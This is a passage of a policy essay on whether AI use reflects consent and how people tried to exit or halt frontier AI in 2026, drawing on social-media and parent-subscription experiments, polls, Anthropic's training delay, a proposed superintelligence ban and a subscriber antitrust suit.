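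Other developers took on more of this work during the year. On 1 May the Pentagon cleared eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not on the list, but that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. If QuitGPT hoped to deter other chief executives from working with the administration, it evidently failed with the leaders of these companies. Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in July that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in the eight agreements, so outsiders can't check whether the other companies obtained clauses like OpenAI's.

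On 31 August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, a portal intended for more than three million military and civilian staff and contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A week later, Biddle published records in which the military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

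The Pentagon may have gained more from competition than any other customer. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in September that about 90% of its classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that Maven had moved months before. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his view that the military should never have relied on one model, and his claim that Maven's users liked ChatGPT better and found Grok faster. The move took over six months, much longer than a ChatGPT user needs, but it worked. Anthropic had tried to restrict what the Pentagon could do, and the Pentagon found suppliers whose terms it could accept. Hirschman's warning that exit helps whoever is able to leave, whatever their aims, applies here. Consumers rewarded Anthropic for its refusal, but only the military's decision to punish it affected which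 models the military used in war.

The people most exposed to that choice, such as the families in Minab, had no account to cancel. Legislators have more direct means. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation into the school strike. QuitGPT's organisers have also turned to politics. *Bleeding the Future*, their later campaign, brings together more than 50 organisations to ask candidates to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund that Brockman helped set up and that the organisers accuse of trying to block AI regulation.

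## Whether using a product shows that people want it to exist

Economists usually assume that people who keep using a product are better off because it exists. Defenders of the AI companies assume the same when they cite a billion weekly users as a sign of public approval. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on TikTok and Instagram and found that many users would prefer that the apps did not exist. The paper calls this a product market trap, meaning that people use a product they wish did not exist because others use it.

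### The experiment with TikTok and Instagram

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) describe the design in detail in an earlier version of the paper. In the summer of 2023 they recruited more than 1,000 American college students and told them about a study in which people would deactivate an app for four weeks in return for money. They then put three questions to students who used the app:

1. How much would you need to be paid to leave for four weeks while everyone else at your university stays?
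2. How much would you need if we had also offered all the other participating students money to leave?
3. Would you want all the participating students, including you, to leave together? What would you pay for that, or need to be paid to accept it?

The researchers designed the payments so that students did best by answering honestly. A computer would draw a random amount, and a student selected for the study would be paid that amount to leave TikTok for a month if it was higher than the price they had asked. Suppose a student needs $50 to leave. If they ask for $100 and the computer draws $70, they miss a deal they would have liked. If they ask for $20 and the computer draws $30, they give up TikTok for less than it is worth to them.

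In the third question, one student would decide whether to shut down the app for everybody, and the researchers would pay each of the others just enough to make up for leaving. A student who chose the shutdown therefore didn't have to feel guilty about the others. If that student went back to the app early, the shutdown would end for everyone.

The table gives the average answers of 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

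| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving when the others have also had an offer | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Users who would be better off if everyone left | 60% | 46% |

The TikTok answers are consistent with each other. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the average user is at −$24 on a campus where everyone has the app, because they would pay $24 to be rid of it. Leaving alone would lose them another $55 and put them at −$79. So they stay, although they would prefer that nobody had it. The user in the earlier numerical example ranked the options in the same order, keeping provider A but wanting a halt.

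Some accounts of the experiment give the two TikTok figures as $59 and $28, which come from a working paper with the same title (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023). The working paper left out everyone who had taken the survey more than once and analysed 291 TikTok users, 80 fewer than the later version, which probably explains the difference. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), uses the published figures of $55 and $24.

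The $39 matters to whether users could escape a trap by agreeing to quit. Most students still wanted money to leave TikTok when the others were leaving too, so they weren't staying only because others were there. The researchers suggest that some might have enjoyed being among the few on campus who could still follow the latest trends. A voluntary pledge to quit would therefore tend to fall apart, since each student would do better by breaking it.

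Averages also hide a good deal of disagreement. Four in ten TikTok users were better off with the app than without it on campus, and the median Instagram user would have needed about $10 to accept a shutdown. The brief explains how this can happen. The earliest users join because they like the product. As their numbers grow, staying out becomes more unpleasant, and people who never liked the idea begin to join. Students who hadn't joined were the most in favor of a shutdown, and 83% of those without TikTok would have paid something to get it off their campus.

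### What daily use reveals

The researchers ran the same experiment on navigation apps such as Google Maps, which 272 students in the main sample used. These students also wanted money to give up their app, but on average they wanted money for a collective shutdown too. Only 5% said they would prefer a world without the apps, compared with 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users. How often students opened an app, or even how much they would need to be paid to stop, wouldn't alone show whether they were glad to have it.

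Use is still evidence of something. It shows that a person prefers using the product to being the one who goes without, while other people carry on as they are. That is roughly what the $55 measures, and companies have good reason to care about it. But use can't show whether the public approves of the product, because users never get to choose a world in which nobody has it. (Approval would not amount to consent in any case, since Simmons's conditions require somebody to ask.)

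The Maps result makes it unlikely that the students simply disliked technology companies or misread the third question. Their reasons for staying are less clear. When the researchers asked those who wanted a world without Instagram why they still used it, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out. Among TikTok users who wanted a world without TikTok, 40% mentioned this fear and 33% mentioned addiction. If addiction keeps someone on TikTok, their use is again poor evidence that they approve of it, but a campus-wide shutdown appeals to them partly because it would help them quit. The researchers also asked how it would feel to be the only one to leave, and a third of these TikTok users expected not to mind. That is somewhat at odds with the idea that they stayed because their classmates did.

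The experiment has other weaknesses, some of which make the trap look bigger than it is. To take part, students had to share their account names and let the researchers check that they had left, and only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who agreed preferred a world without it, compared with 39% of those who refused, so the figure for all the Instagram users in the survey was probably about 47%. The students were also on their summer holidays and may have had fewer other ways of seeing one another.

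The collective shutdown never took place because it required two thirds of a university's students to sign up, and no university came close. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of success at 45% on average, and the researchers concede that their wording came close to deception. Still, the students who thought a shutdown more likely were no less keen on it.

Four weeks is also a short time. A student might welcome a month's break from TikTok but not want to lose it for good, which could be why 60% favoured the shutdown and only 33% favoured a world without the app. For Instagram the gap ran the other way, with 46% favouring the shutdown and 57% a world without the app, and I don't know of a good explanation. Some of the researchers have since founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups of people to take breaks from social media together, so they now have a commercial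 interest in such breaks.

Even so, using a product doesn't always show that people approve of it. To establish this, the researchers needed only one popular product that many of its own users would pay to remove, and they seem to have found one, or perhaps two. But they chose apps that exist to connect people, where the pressure to join is about as strong as it gets, so their results don't settle whether AI is like TikTok or like Maps.

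### Parents and AI subscriptions

Three of the four economists went on to study AI. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18. The two main experiments, in spring 2025, involved 1,992 parents from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

Each parent stated the most they would pay for three months of Claude Pro, Anthropic's paid plan, for their child to use for schoolwork. The subscription was worth $60, and one in every 100 participants would receive either the subscription or a cash bonus, under rules much like those of the TikTok study. Parents gave a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. On average, they offered $1.83 more for every ten-percentage-point increase in that share. Their offers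 rose by about $11, or more than 60%, between the 20% and 80% situations.

Parents who answer four versions of a question in a row may guess what the researchers are looking for. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 186 parents who saw only one version each. Those who read that 20% of teenagers used AI offered $17.98 on average, and those who read 80% offered $26.02. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment but still large.

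The researchers also varied what they told parents about the risks. In the first experiment, of 993 American parents, everyone read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they are using it. About half also read that students who had used AI for a semester later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. On average, these parents came to expect AI to harm their children's skills rather than improve them, but they offered as much for the subscription as the other parents did.

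Reading about the risk did change what parents wanted for everyone. Bursztyn and colleagues asked parents whether they would prefer that "no student was allowed to use AI tools" and that children learned as they used to. Of the parents who had read about the risk, 57% said yes, compared with 44% of the rest.

The parents who read the warning knew about a drawback and still wanted the product, but more of them also wanted a rule banning it for all students. One parent wrote that they let their teenager use AI so the teenager wouldn't fall behind their peers. This bears on the argument that people who know the drawbacks of AI and keep using it must accept them.

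Popularity might instead have raised the price because parents took it as a sign that AI works well. If so, parents who heard that more teenagers used AI should have rated it more highly and been less inclined to ban it. In a separate experiment, the researchers told some parents that 40% of teenagers in their state used AI and others that 80% did. The two groups did not differ significantly in how good they thought AI was or in how many wanted a ban.

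The parents' study is weaker than the TikTok study in one important respect, because the parents had no money at stake in the collective choice and could favour a ban without giving anything up. Some parents supported a ban but let their own child use AI. When the researchers asked them why, the most common reason was a fear of falling behind, but only about a fifth mentioned it. The researchers think the true share is higher, which is plausible because people don't always volunteer such a motive.

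The sample may not be typical either. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, a 2025 working paper by Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, reports that only 49.9% of parents passed a comprehension test on the payment rules, and the rest could not continue.

Several of the results are fairly favourable to AI. Most of the parents who had read only about its benefits did not want a ban. A stronger warning, based on a policy report that reviewed many studies, reduced what parents would pay, although they still offered more when more teenagers used AI. So information can affect demand if it is alarming enough. In an experiment with 202 parents, 56% would ban apps that solve maths problems for the student, but only 39% would ban a tutoring program that guides students towards the answer. Many parents seem to object to a way of using AI in school rather than to its existence.

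### Where the pressure to use AI comes from

The fear that keeps students on Instagram doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT, because nobody needs ChatGPT to keep in touch with friends. The nearest equivalent is competition. If universities admit a fixed number of students, AI that improves every applicant's essay leaves them all with the same chance as before, and an applicant who refuses to use it is worse off. The same is true of job applications when everyone's covering letter improves. In these cases, people could sensibly use AI while wishing that nobody did.

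Much AI use is different. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or for help with a rash benefits just as much whether or not their neighbours use one, as with a navigation app. Work falls in between. A programmer may start using AI because colleagues have, but if the team then produces better software, customers benefit and the programmer might too. The pressure is real, but the result could leave most people better off, unlike a contest for a fixed number of places, which can't improve everyone's position.

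I therefore expect that an experiment like the one on TikTok would find that some AI users are trapped, most likely students and job seekers, and that others are not. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* describes a 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina who felt she had to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even if it conflicted with her ethics. She is only one example, but her situation fits the theory.

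Companies can profit from this sort of pressure. The policy brief on social media points out that a firm can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. For instance, iPhones show messages from other phones in green, which some teenagers find embarrassing. AI products have no equivalent feature, but Axios describes the frontier labs as telling people to get on board or be left behind, and that warning may sell subscriptions even if it is sincere.

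More competition among providers wouldn't necessarily help. Nearly all the students in the social media study already used several platforms, so a lack of alternatives wasn't what kept them on TikTok. According to the brief, dividing the market among more platforms probably wouldn't free them. Likewise, a parent who buys Claude Pro so that a child can keep up with other children could buy a rival's subscription instead, but those children would still have AI.

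### What AI users tell pollsters

Surveys can ask people directly about the collective choice, although most ask about the pace of AI or its regulation rather than whether it should exist. The most useful surveys for the argument about consent separate users from non-users. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this for 1,320 American adults interviewed in June and July. It defines heavy users as people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users as people who had used it less.

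| Answer | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done about the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over ten years | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI will have a negative impact | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

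Nearly two thirds of heavy users wanted more regulation, and 6% thought there was already too much. This is evidence against treating their use as approval of how the companies now operate. The answers on data centres are also striking but harder to interpret, because people often want a service without wanting its buildings near them.

But heavy users were much more hopeful than everyone else. They were evenly divided on whether AI would be good or bad for the country, while non-users expected harm by six to one. More heavy users expected AI to improve education and skills than to worsen them (44% to 31%). In the centre's previous survey, in February and March, 72% of heavy users expected AI to benefit medical research and only 10% expected it to do harm. Using AI may make people like it, or people who like it may use it more. Either way, the typical heavy user doesn't seem to want AI abolished.

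Larger majorities appear when surveys ask about AI's speed. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, summarised by the news site AInauten, 49% used chatbots and 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. Those figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% of adults, or about a quarter of chatbot users, must both use chatbots and think AI is moving too fast. The true share is probably much higher. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older people do, and 48% of them expected AI to have negative effects on society.

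Other polls had similar results. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In January, Fox News asked 1,005 registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development. Six in ten said it was moving "too quickly" and a third said the pace was about right, according to Bevan's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026).

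Americans have also grown more uneasy about AI over the longer term. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In November 2021, when the question was worded slightly differently, the figures were 37% and 18%. Most of the change had happened by the summer of 2023, and the answers have barely moved since, even though many more people now use AI.

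The same Fox poll contains one of the better results for the companies. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 45% of voters under 30 said AI had helped them and 28% said it had harmed them. We should take these young people at their word, since they know their own lives better than a pollster does, but their answers depend on what they were comparing AI use with. A student in a trap could truthfully say that AI had helped, meaning that having it was better than being the only one without it, and the average TikTok user in the experiment could have said the same of TikTok.

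Frequent users may also differ from other people in whom they trust. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that frequent users supported regulation too but were more open to technology companies taking part in it. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it has an interest in showing that the public wants tighter rules, but this result fits the Annenberg figures, in which heavy users were the most satisfied with what the government had done.

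Someone who says that AI is moving too fast might want a permanent ban, a one-year pause or just better testing, and support for regulation is even vaguer. These surveys are therefore good evidence that many users dislike how AI is being developed, but weak evidence that they would vote for a collective halt.

Someone who isn't in a trap could also be delighted with today's ChatGPT and still not want OpenAI to build anything more powerful. The 2023 working paper reports a similar result from a survey in which American consumers were asked whether Apple should release a new iPhone every year or every other year. Of those who owned an iPhone, 91% preferred every other year. They gave up nothing by answering this way, and the question didn't mention what they might lose from slower improvement. Still, their answer doesn't show that they disliked their phones, and Apple couldn't have learned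 from its sales that they wanted new models less often.

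## Attempts to do without frontier AI or to stop its development

People who object to what AI companies are building next can give up AI, run a model of their own, hope that a developer slows down, or campaign for a law that stops all developers. People tried each of these in 2026, but none of the attempts came close to a full exit from frontier AI.

### Refusing to use AI

About half of American adults told Pew in February 2026 that they did not use chatbots. Some have probably never needed one. But the non-users in the Annenberg survey were mostly pessimistic about AI, so many may have stronger reasons for avoiding chatbots.

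Abstainers avoid having a chatbot company store their health questions, helping to pay for the next model, and coming to rely on a product that its maker can withdraw. They still read emails that colleagues wrote with AI, and they may reach a chatbot when they phone the bank. They also put less pressure on the companies than people who quit, because OpenAI can count cancelled subscriptions, as it presumably did during the QuitGPT boycott, but not people who never had an account.

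Abstaining from AI is less of a disadvantage when other people abstain too. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced limits that cover very large groups (*Education Week*, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, 2026). New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, but not high schools. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, which may not be permanent.

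Limits like these relieve some of the pressure found in the experiments with parents. If a whole district stops using AI, a child who writes essays unaided needn't fall behind the rest of the class. But students in Los Angeles will still compete for university places with students from districts that allow AI, and New York's ban ends just as that competition begins to matter. Neither district can easily stop a child from using ChatGPT at home.

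The limits also apply to families who think AI helps their children learn. Those who can afford it could move their children to a private school, the exit Hirschman described, though some would now do so to get more AI. The rest can complain or vote. So even this modest form of collective abstention required a public authority to decide for people who disagreed with it.

### Running an open-weight model

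Open-weight models suit people who want AI without a provider. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't raise the price, read the conversations or withdraw the model as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The licence may still forbid some uses. The model also keeps the behaviours its developer trained into it, including refusals, though a skilled user can train many of these away.

The main practical obstacle is size. Kimi K2, which China's Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. People can run much smaller models at home if they accept weaker answers. To use the best open-weight models, they usually have to pay a company that runs them on its own servers, which makes them subject to a provider's terms again. Unlike ChatGPT's users, though, they can change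 providers without giving up the model, because several companies can offer the same one.

The best open-weight models are also somewhat out of date. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model on one independent index was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models in general (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). If that is right, someone who relies on open weights has roughly what the frontier offered at some point in the past year. The lag hardly matters for a recipe or a covering letter, but it matters more to a programmer whose competitors use the newest model.

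Many people who choose open-weight models want to avoid OpenAI and Anthropic, but they may still be using those companies' work indirectly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cites an unnamed American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with the Chinese developers who call it one factor among several. Either way, open-weight models would probably improve more slowly if American frontier models stopped improving.

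Their developers need chips as well. Since 19 November, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If Moonshot loses that computing power entirely, it expects to release major models about half as often as before, with a year or more between releases, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

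Users of open weights can keep an old model for as long as they like, but they also depend on what developers decide to release. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Bloomberg reports that it launched Qwen4-Max in November without them. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. The people who run the model had no more say in that decision than ChatGPT's users have in OpenAI's rules, though it may well have been sensible.

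Nobody can recall a published model. This protects its users from the developer, but it is a problem for people who object to frontier AI because dangerous capabilities are spreading.

### One developer slows down

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment,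 according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Customers could still use the existing Claude models during the six-week delay. Amodei described the delay as very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The likely explanation is that the delay holds up one training run while Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic could therefore lose a good part of its lead over OpenAI while hardly affecting when somebody builds a dangerous model.

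Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants this to be a first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones, and he proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model. The table shows how much they would delay each milestone.

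| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days | – |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks | Superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in Lifland's case) | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Automation of nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months | Superintelligence: 126 days |

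The two columns come from the same underlying model, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the figures are. The figures suggest that a repeated wait achieves more than a single delay. But Gould and Bostock point out that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but none of these measures would provide that much time.

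Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, but Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and a newly listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors about its plans.

A more basic limitation is that Anthropic alone made the decision and can reverse it. In February 2026, according to the law firm Cravath (2026), the company dropped its promise to delay potentially dangerous research in cases where it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that developers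 can build it safely. So someone who wants a halt to AI development can't get one by becoming Anthropic's customer.

Amodei answers that one company's good practices spread to its rivals. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. In Hirschman's terms, the recruits combine exit with voice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that a company has to race towards superintelligence to influence its rivals, which makes them race too. Recruits can probably get a rival to improve its testing this way, but they seem less likely to get it to stop developing frontier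 AI.

### Proposals to stop everyone

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, were among the first to sign it.

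Under the second condition, public buy-in, people could refuse superintelligence even if every scientist agreed that it was safe. They might have other reasons, such as not wanting machines to do all the important work. But the statement doesn't specify how to measure buy-in or who would decide that there was enough. It is a petition, so no developer has to follow it.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a more cautious statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies and countries were under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not say when anyone should use them.

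The most ambitious proposal with legal force is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. A summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and press reports give its main terms:

- Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. The summary defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
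- Development of advanced AI would pause until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would submit their plans before development and need approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).
- People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.
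- The United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, argues that the text goes much further. The bill also prohibits any system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can do this. Reason adds that the bill prohibits possessing such a system as well as building one, and that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations.

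On that reading, the Act could outlaw some open-weight models that people already run on their own machines. A halt normally leaves existing models in place. Banning them too would come closer to the full exit that people who fear AI want, but it would be much harder on people who rely on it. A narrower definition of the traits would presumably avoid outlawing these models.

Some people who want strict rules also think the bill goes too far. Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI in the same month, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country. He would accept a new agency and perhaps a temporary pause, even one lasting years. Supporting a boycott is compatible with opposing a permanent ban, since people can leave a boycott when they like.

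The dispute about acting alone mostly concerns China. An American law can't stop Moonshot or DeepSeek, so people worried about extinction would still face any risk from their models. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Lifland would have the United States pause first anyway, to gain time and show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

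Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the two countries would have to slow down together. On Lifland's reading, Amodei believes that good choices and a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. If Amodei is right, a halt would sacrifice a great deal for little extra safety, but on Lifland's view a slowdown in one country is only a first step.

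The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress of the time, although several current employees of AI companies supported it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. According to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Sanders plans to try again in January 2027 with a Senate majority behind him. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar has also suggested a shorter bill covering only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. President Trump, who could veto either bill, told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

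Campaigners have had more success locally. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centre development in the November midterms. Residents who keep a data centre out of their town avoid the noise and the strain on the local grid. But the company can build it elsewhere, and the models it trains there will affect the first town just as much.

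### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these products, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. They filed the complaint in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers. They argue that the agreement broke antitrust law, which forbids rivals to agree not to compete, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

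According to the complaint, the coordination began with the employees' statement in July, and most of it happened on 12 September. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that day, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with it.

The companies had not commented when Huamani's report appeared the next day, but some of their likely answers are already public. Amodei writes in his essay that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He acknowledges the antitrust problem and suggests that the government mediate, or at least issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't believe it had to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin the work. A plaintiff could quote this as a sign that the companies meant to coordinate without permission. Altman could truthfully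 respond that OpenAI was free to start on its own safety work.

The companies could also argue that they endorsed a proposal in public and never made an agreement with one another. American courts generally protect rivals who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. If the court found a private agreement, a good purpose might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and said that such arguments should be made to Congress.

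The plaintiffs object to rival AI companies taking what they call a "shortcut" and "substitut[ing] collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object if a company decides to slow down by itself, so Anthropic's delay in November would seem acceptable to them. They also don't mind the companies asking for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. So although the case appears at first to set customers who want AI to improve as fast as competition can make it against members of the public who want it to stop, the plaintiffs' position is narrower.

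Part of this objection should appeal to people who want a halt. If four executives can agree among themselves how fast AI develops, they can also agree to speed up again, or to use safety as an excuse for keeping out new competitors. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. A republican could make the same complaint about unchecked power without caring about the value of a subscription.

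The plaintiffs' alternative is much weaker. They argue that a competitive market allows for responsibility and genuine progress, but holding each company accountable to its customers works badly for a harm that no company can prevent alone. The employees made nearly this point in their July statement when they described the pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The plaintiffs cite that statement as evidence of a conspiracy, but it is also good evidence that individual restraint won't be enough.

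The two sides don't have equal access to a court either. The proposed class contains only paying users, a small minority of those who use chatbots. Antitrust law gives them a claim when rivals agree to compete less, but it gives people outside the class no similar claim when rivals compete in a way that endangers everyone. This doesn't show that the customers are wrong, since antitrust law exists to protect buyers and other laws deal with dangerous products. But a judge in this case could decide whether the companies had wronged their subscribers without considering whether the public was entitled to a halt.

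If the plaintiffs win, the companies will need a law or an exemption before they can agree to slow down together. An exemption looks unlikely for now. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who worries about collusion, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give the companies one.

### People who never agreed to stop

Supporters of a halt argue that AI companies may not impose risks on people who never agreed to them. The main objection is that a halt would also be imposed without consent, because a government would be denying better AI to people who never agreed to stop. It would bind the subscribers in the lawsuit, along with programmers, teachers and patients who want better models, and they would have no exempt provider to switch to.

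Halting frontier AI development could lead to serious losses. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is even partly right, some people who would otherwise have lived would die during a long halt. Supporters of a halt can reply that extinction, unlike a mistaken pause, is irreversible. That is a strong reason for caution where the risk is real, but it doesn't help the people who die in the meantime.

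Consent can't settle whether frontier AI development should continue, because either outcome would bind people who object to it. Individual vetoes, which Häggström rejected for society-wide risks, don't help either, since vetoing one outcome would impose the other. The better question is who should decide, and by what procedure.

Elections and legislation are a much more legitimate way to decide whether to halt frontier AI development than the market or a private agreement. They count people whether or not they use AI, while the market leaves out non-users and a private agreement to slow down leaves out users. Legislators have to defend a halt in public, courts can review how an agency applies it, and a later Congress can repeal it. People who lose the vote have not consented to the result in Simmons's sense, but they had the share in the decision that Lazar asks for, and they can try to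 reverse it.

Voting can still produce a halt whose total losses exceed its total gains. In the earlier numerical example, a user who put the common harm at 40 would gain 10 from a halt, and one who put it at 10 would lose 20. If 60 people out of 100 were in the first group and 40 in the second, a majority would vote for the halt, although the first group would gain 600 in total and the second would lose 800. A market would avoid that loss, but only because all 100 would keep using AI however bad the harm was.

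Legislators can reduce the losses by choosing what to stop. The halt in the example removes today's products as well as the harm. If all the harm came from models not yet built, a law could ban those without affecting provider A. Both groups would then keep the 30 that A is worth to them and be better off than they are now. Only people who expected a lot from future models would lose. A ban on fully automated AI research would be closer to such a law than a ban on every system that shows a precursor trait.

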